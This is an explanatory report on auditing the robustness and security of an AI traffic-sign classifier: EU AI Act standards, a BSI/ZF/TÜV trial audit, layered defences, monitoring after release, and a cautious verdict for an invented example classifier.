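The standards were so late that Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, changed their procedure. A draft that does well in the public enquiry can now skip the formal vote, with any comments held for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard for the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026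 and its legal effect to 14 October.

EN 18286 covers quality management, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, links it especially to Article 17 of the Act. It concerns how a company organises its work, so following it is not evidence that the company's classifier resists attacks. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, would be more relevant, but iTeh Standards lists it as a draft, with publication planned for January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development.

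| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft, planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI trustworthiness, part 1 | In development |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | Published 2018, not specific to AI |
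| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Published 2021, not specific to AI |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety and AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 |

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, is a voluntary framework that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the example classifier, mapping would include writing the threat model, measuring would include running the tests, and managing would include deciding which remaining risks to accept. The framework does not set a pass mark, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

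### What auditors are able to check

In a second whitepaper on auditable AI in 2022, Berghoff and colleagues asked which properties of an AI system auditors can already check. Their "certification readiness matrix" has a row for each stage of a system's life and a column for each of seven properties, such as security, robustness and traceability. Each cell gets a score from 0 (nobody can audit this) to 10 (fully auditable).

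Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest because auditors can adapt methods they already use for other products. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most further work. The first finished EU standard covers quality management, which auditors also know how to check.

The scores are weak evidence. Berghoff and colleagues set them by intuition and warn against overrating them. They scored the applications from ten workshop talks separately and kept the highest score for each cell, so the matrix can look good even if no single application is auditable in every respect. The matrix dates from 2022, and the methods have developed since.

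### A trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al.) describes a trial by the car parts maker ZF, the German agency BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. They drew up 50 requirements by adapting vehicle standards to neural networks, then tried out three of them. They chose a traffic sign assistant, which shows signs to the driver, from ten uses of AI in cars. They rated its relevance to safety as low, but it was simple and cheap to test.

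The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common network design, trained on 43 classes of German signs. Its accuracy on ordinary images was above 99%, according to the BSI slide deck *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023).

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 90% in the worst case | Simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.7%) | Fail |
| Accuracy above 90% in the worst case | Digital adversarial attack | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.4%) | Fail |
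| Independent training, test and evaluation data | Review of code and documents | Three separate data sets | Pass |
| Explained decisions | Grad-CAM heat maps, 60 images per class | Maps mark the centre of the image | Pass |

The rain result is the most useful for a buyer, because rain is common in Germany and doesn't require an attacker. The developers trained the network without any altered images, so adding rainy ones to the training data might improve the result considerably. Someone would also have to check that the simulated rain resembles real rain.

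The attack result is harder to interpret because Alagarswamy and colleagues give a perturbation budget of 0.3 but no norm. If every pixel value could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget was almost ten times the usual 8/255. An undefended network would normally score about zero at that budget, so 21% would suggest that the attack was badly run. If 0.3 was a limit on the L₂ norm of the whole change, the test was much milder. The network fails either way, since a better attack could only lower its score, but the 21% can't be compared with other robustness scores.

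The two passes are weaker evidence than the two failures. Splitting the pictures into three separate sets ensures that no picture is in two of them, but two pictures of the same sign could still end up in different sets. Alagarswamy and colleagues themselves warn against splitting up images from one recording. In the heat map test, the sign is usually in the centre because a preceding program would normally cut it out of the camera picture. A method that always marked the centre would have passed, and so would a network that relied on a sticker in the middle of the sign. Repeating the test with the signs moved off-centre would have been a simple control.

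The trial left 47 requirements untested and included no test for backdoors. It took place entirely in simulation and covered only the classifier, without the detector that finds signs or the rest of the car. The researchers tried only a digital attack, though they consider physical attacks a larger threat. They chose the 90% limit only as an illustration and would leave the real figure to experts on the particular use.

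BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* calls the project a first step towards a technical guideline. B2B Cyber Security describes a follow-up project to develop concrete test criteria, and von Twickel plans to test industrial systems as part of it.

### Combining several defences

Since no test or defence is reliable enough alone, the usual advice is to combine them. Berghoff and colleagues (2020) argue that attackers who adapt may get past any single published defence. They see protections inside the network as the last line of defence and want companies to add others, such as background checks on staff, signed data, extra sensors and human supervision. The TrojAI results support combining defences against backdoors, because scanners did worse on unfamiliar models and even the best repair left some triggers working.

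For the example classifier, the layers could look like this:

| Layer | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Tampering after the records begin | Data that was already poisoned |
| Tests and scans before release | Known attacks and types of trigger | New attacks, well-hidden backdoors |
| Input checks in the car | Images unlike the usual ones | Attacks designed to look ordinary |
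| A map or second classifier | Errors made by one source | Errors that both sources make |
| Monitoring | Repeated faults on the road | The first harmful error |

The main objection is that layers can share a weakness. The chance that two classifiers A and B both fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

The example classifier mislabels 39% of the test images under attack at L∞ 8/255. Suppose the car accepts a label only if a second, equally robust classifier gives the same label. If the two fail independently, both will mislabel about 15% of the attacked images. If 80% of the attacks that fool the first also fool the second, both will mislabel about 31%, so adding the second classifier helps little.

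Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the second figure may well be more realistic. Berghoff and colleagues recommend using different kinds of model trained on separately collected data, but they call the expected benefit an intuition. An assessor can measure this benefit by running the images that fooled one classifier through the other. Two classifiers built from the same pretrained weights could even share a backdoor.

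Some attacks exploit the camera's lack of context. BSI describes signs projected onto walls or shown on electronic billboards, which a camera system mistakes for real ones. Adding a second classifier would not solve this, because both would correctly identify a speed limit sign that the car should not obey. A map can help because it does not depend on the camera, but it may be out of date at roadworks.

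A second classifier will also sometimes disagree with the first on ordinary pictures. If both are 98% accurate and their errors are independent, this will happen on about 4% of them. When the classifiers disagree, the car needs a safe way to act without a label. It can ask the driver only if someone is ready to take over, which rules this out for fully driverless cars.

### Monitoring after release

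Test results apply only to the version tested. Berghoff and colleagues point out that these results can quickly become obsolete if a model keeps learning from new data, which also gives attackers more chances to poison it. The maker should therefore repeat the tests after each retraining and record the hash of the approved weights so that it can tell which version is in a car.

Monitoring should also track disagreements at individual locations. Suppose the example classifier disagrees with the map on 2% of the signs it reads, and 1,000 of the maker's cars pass a certain stop sign every day. About 20 disagreements a day would be normal there, so a sticker that raised the number to 300 would be obvious. Among 10 million readings a day across all cars, the extra 280 would raise the overall rate by less than 0.003 percentage points, and nobody would notice.

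This method would miss an attacker who shows a trigger to one car and then leaves, and it cannot prevent the first accident. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires monitoring after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A company that releases a classifier before then will need its own monitoring plan.

### A verdict for the example classifier

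Berghoff and colleagues ask how much residual risk society should accept, and compare the problem to a driving test, which does not guarantee that a person will always drive well. The comparison is reasonable, but cars with the same classifier share its weaknesses, while human drivers make different mistakes. Approval should therefore depend on how the car behaves when the classifier gives it a wrong label.

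The following verdict uses the invented results and applies only to the tested version.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 98% clean accuracy | About 2 errors in 100 pictures like those in the test set | Bad weather, rare signs, other countries |
| 61% robust and 38% certified accuracy at L∞ 8/255 | Between 38% and 61% of the test images withstand every small change | Stickers and other large changes |
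| Clean backdoor scan | A backdoor of a kind the scanner detects is less likely | Other kinds of backdoor |
| Heat maps passed sanity checks | The maps depend on what the network learned | Whether the maps are right |

Given these results, the maker can use the classifier to show signs to a driver who watches the road and remains in control. The car can also sound a warning when the driver exceeds the displayed limit. If the car judged each sign from a single picture, a driver who passes 200 signs would see about four displayed incorrectly. These errors would be annoying, but the driver can look at the real sign.

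The classifier must not decide alone whether the car stops at a junction, and it must not raise the car's speed unless a map or another independent source confirms the limit. No driverless car may use the classifier as its only source for signs. An attack that makes small changes to the images succeeds on more than a third of them, and nobody has tested the classifier against stickers, the most likely attack.

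Before the classifier gets any control over the car, the maker has to test it with printed stickers on real signs, in rain and at night. The maker also has to report how often the classifier mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, and how often the map and the classifier are wrong at the same time. Good results could change the verdict, but better heat maps alone could not, because they would not reduce the classifier's errors.

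While the classifier is in use, the maker must track where it disagrees with the map, drivers' reports of wrong signs, newly published attacks and any backdoor discovered in the pretrained weights. If the classifier starts to read stop signs as speed limits at one place, the maker should have someone inspect the sign the same day. If the cause is a sticker that fools the classifier in many cars, the maker should switch off the display of speed limits until it has a fix.

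### Common errors in such verdicts

Combining the results into one score is a mistake because it can hide important differences between classifiers. The classifier's clean, robust and certified accuracies of 98%, 61% and 38% average about 66%. Another classifier with 90%, 55% and 52% would have the same average but misread five times as many ordinary signs. A combined score also lets a good result on one risk make up for a bad one on another. A clean backdoor scan doesn't protect a car if a sticker can still fool its classifier, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

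A clean scan does not prove that the classifier has no backdoor, because the scanner may miss kinds of backdoor that nobody tested it on. The heat maps do not make up for this, and BSI doubts that anyone can reliably use such explanations to assess products.

People can also misread the certified figure, which does not mean that the classifier is safe on 38% of roads.

Finally, if a report leaves out an untested risk, readers may assume the classifier passed a test for it. If the verdict above had listed only the tests the maker ran, it would have left out stickers, and a hurried reader might have approved the classifier for junctions. The verdict needs a separate line for every risk in the threat model, even if the entry is "not tested".
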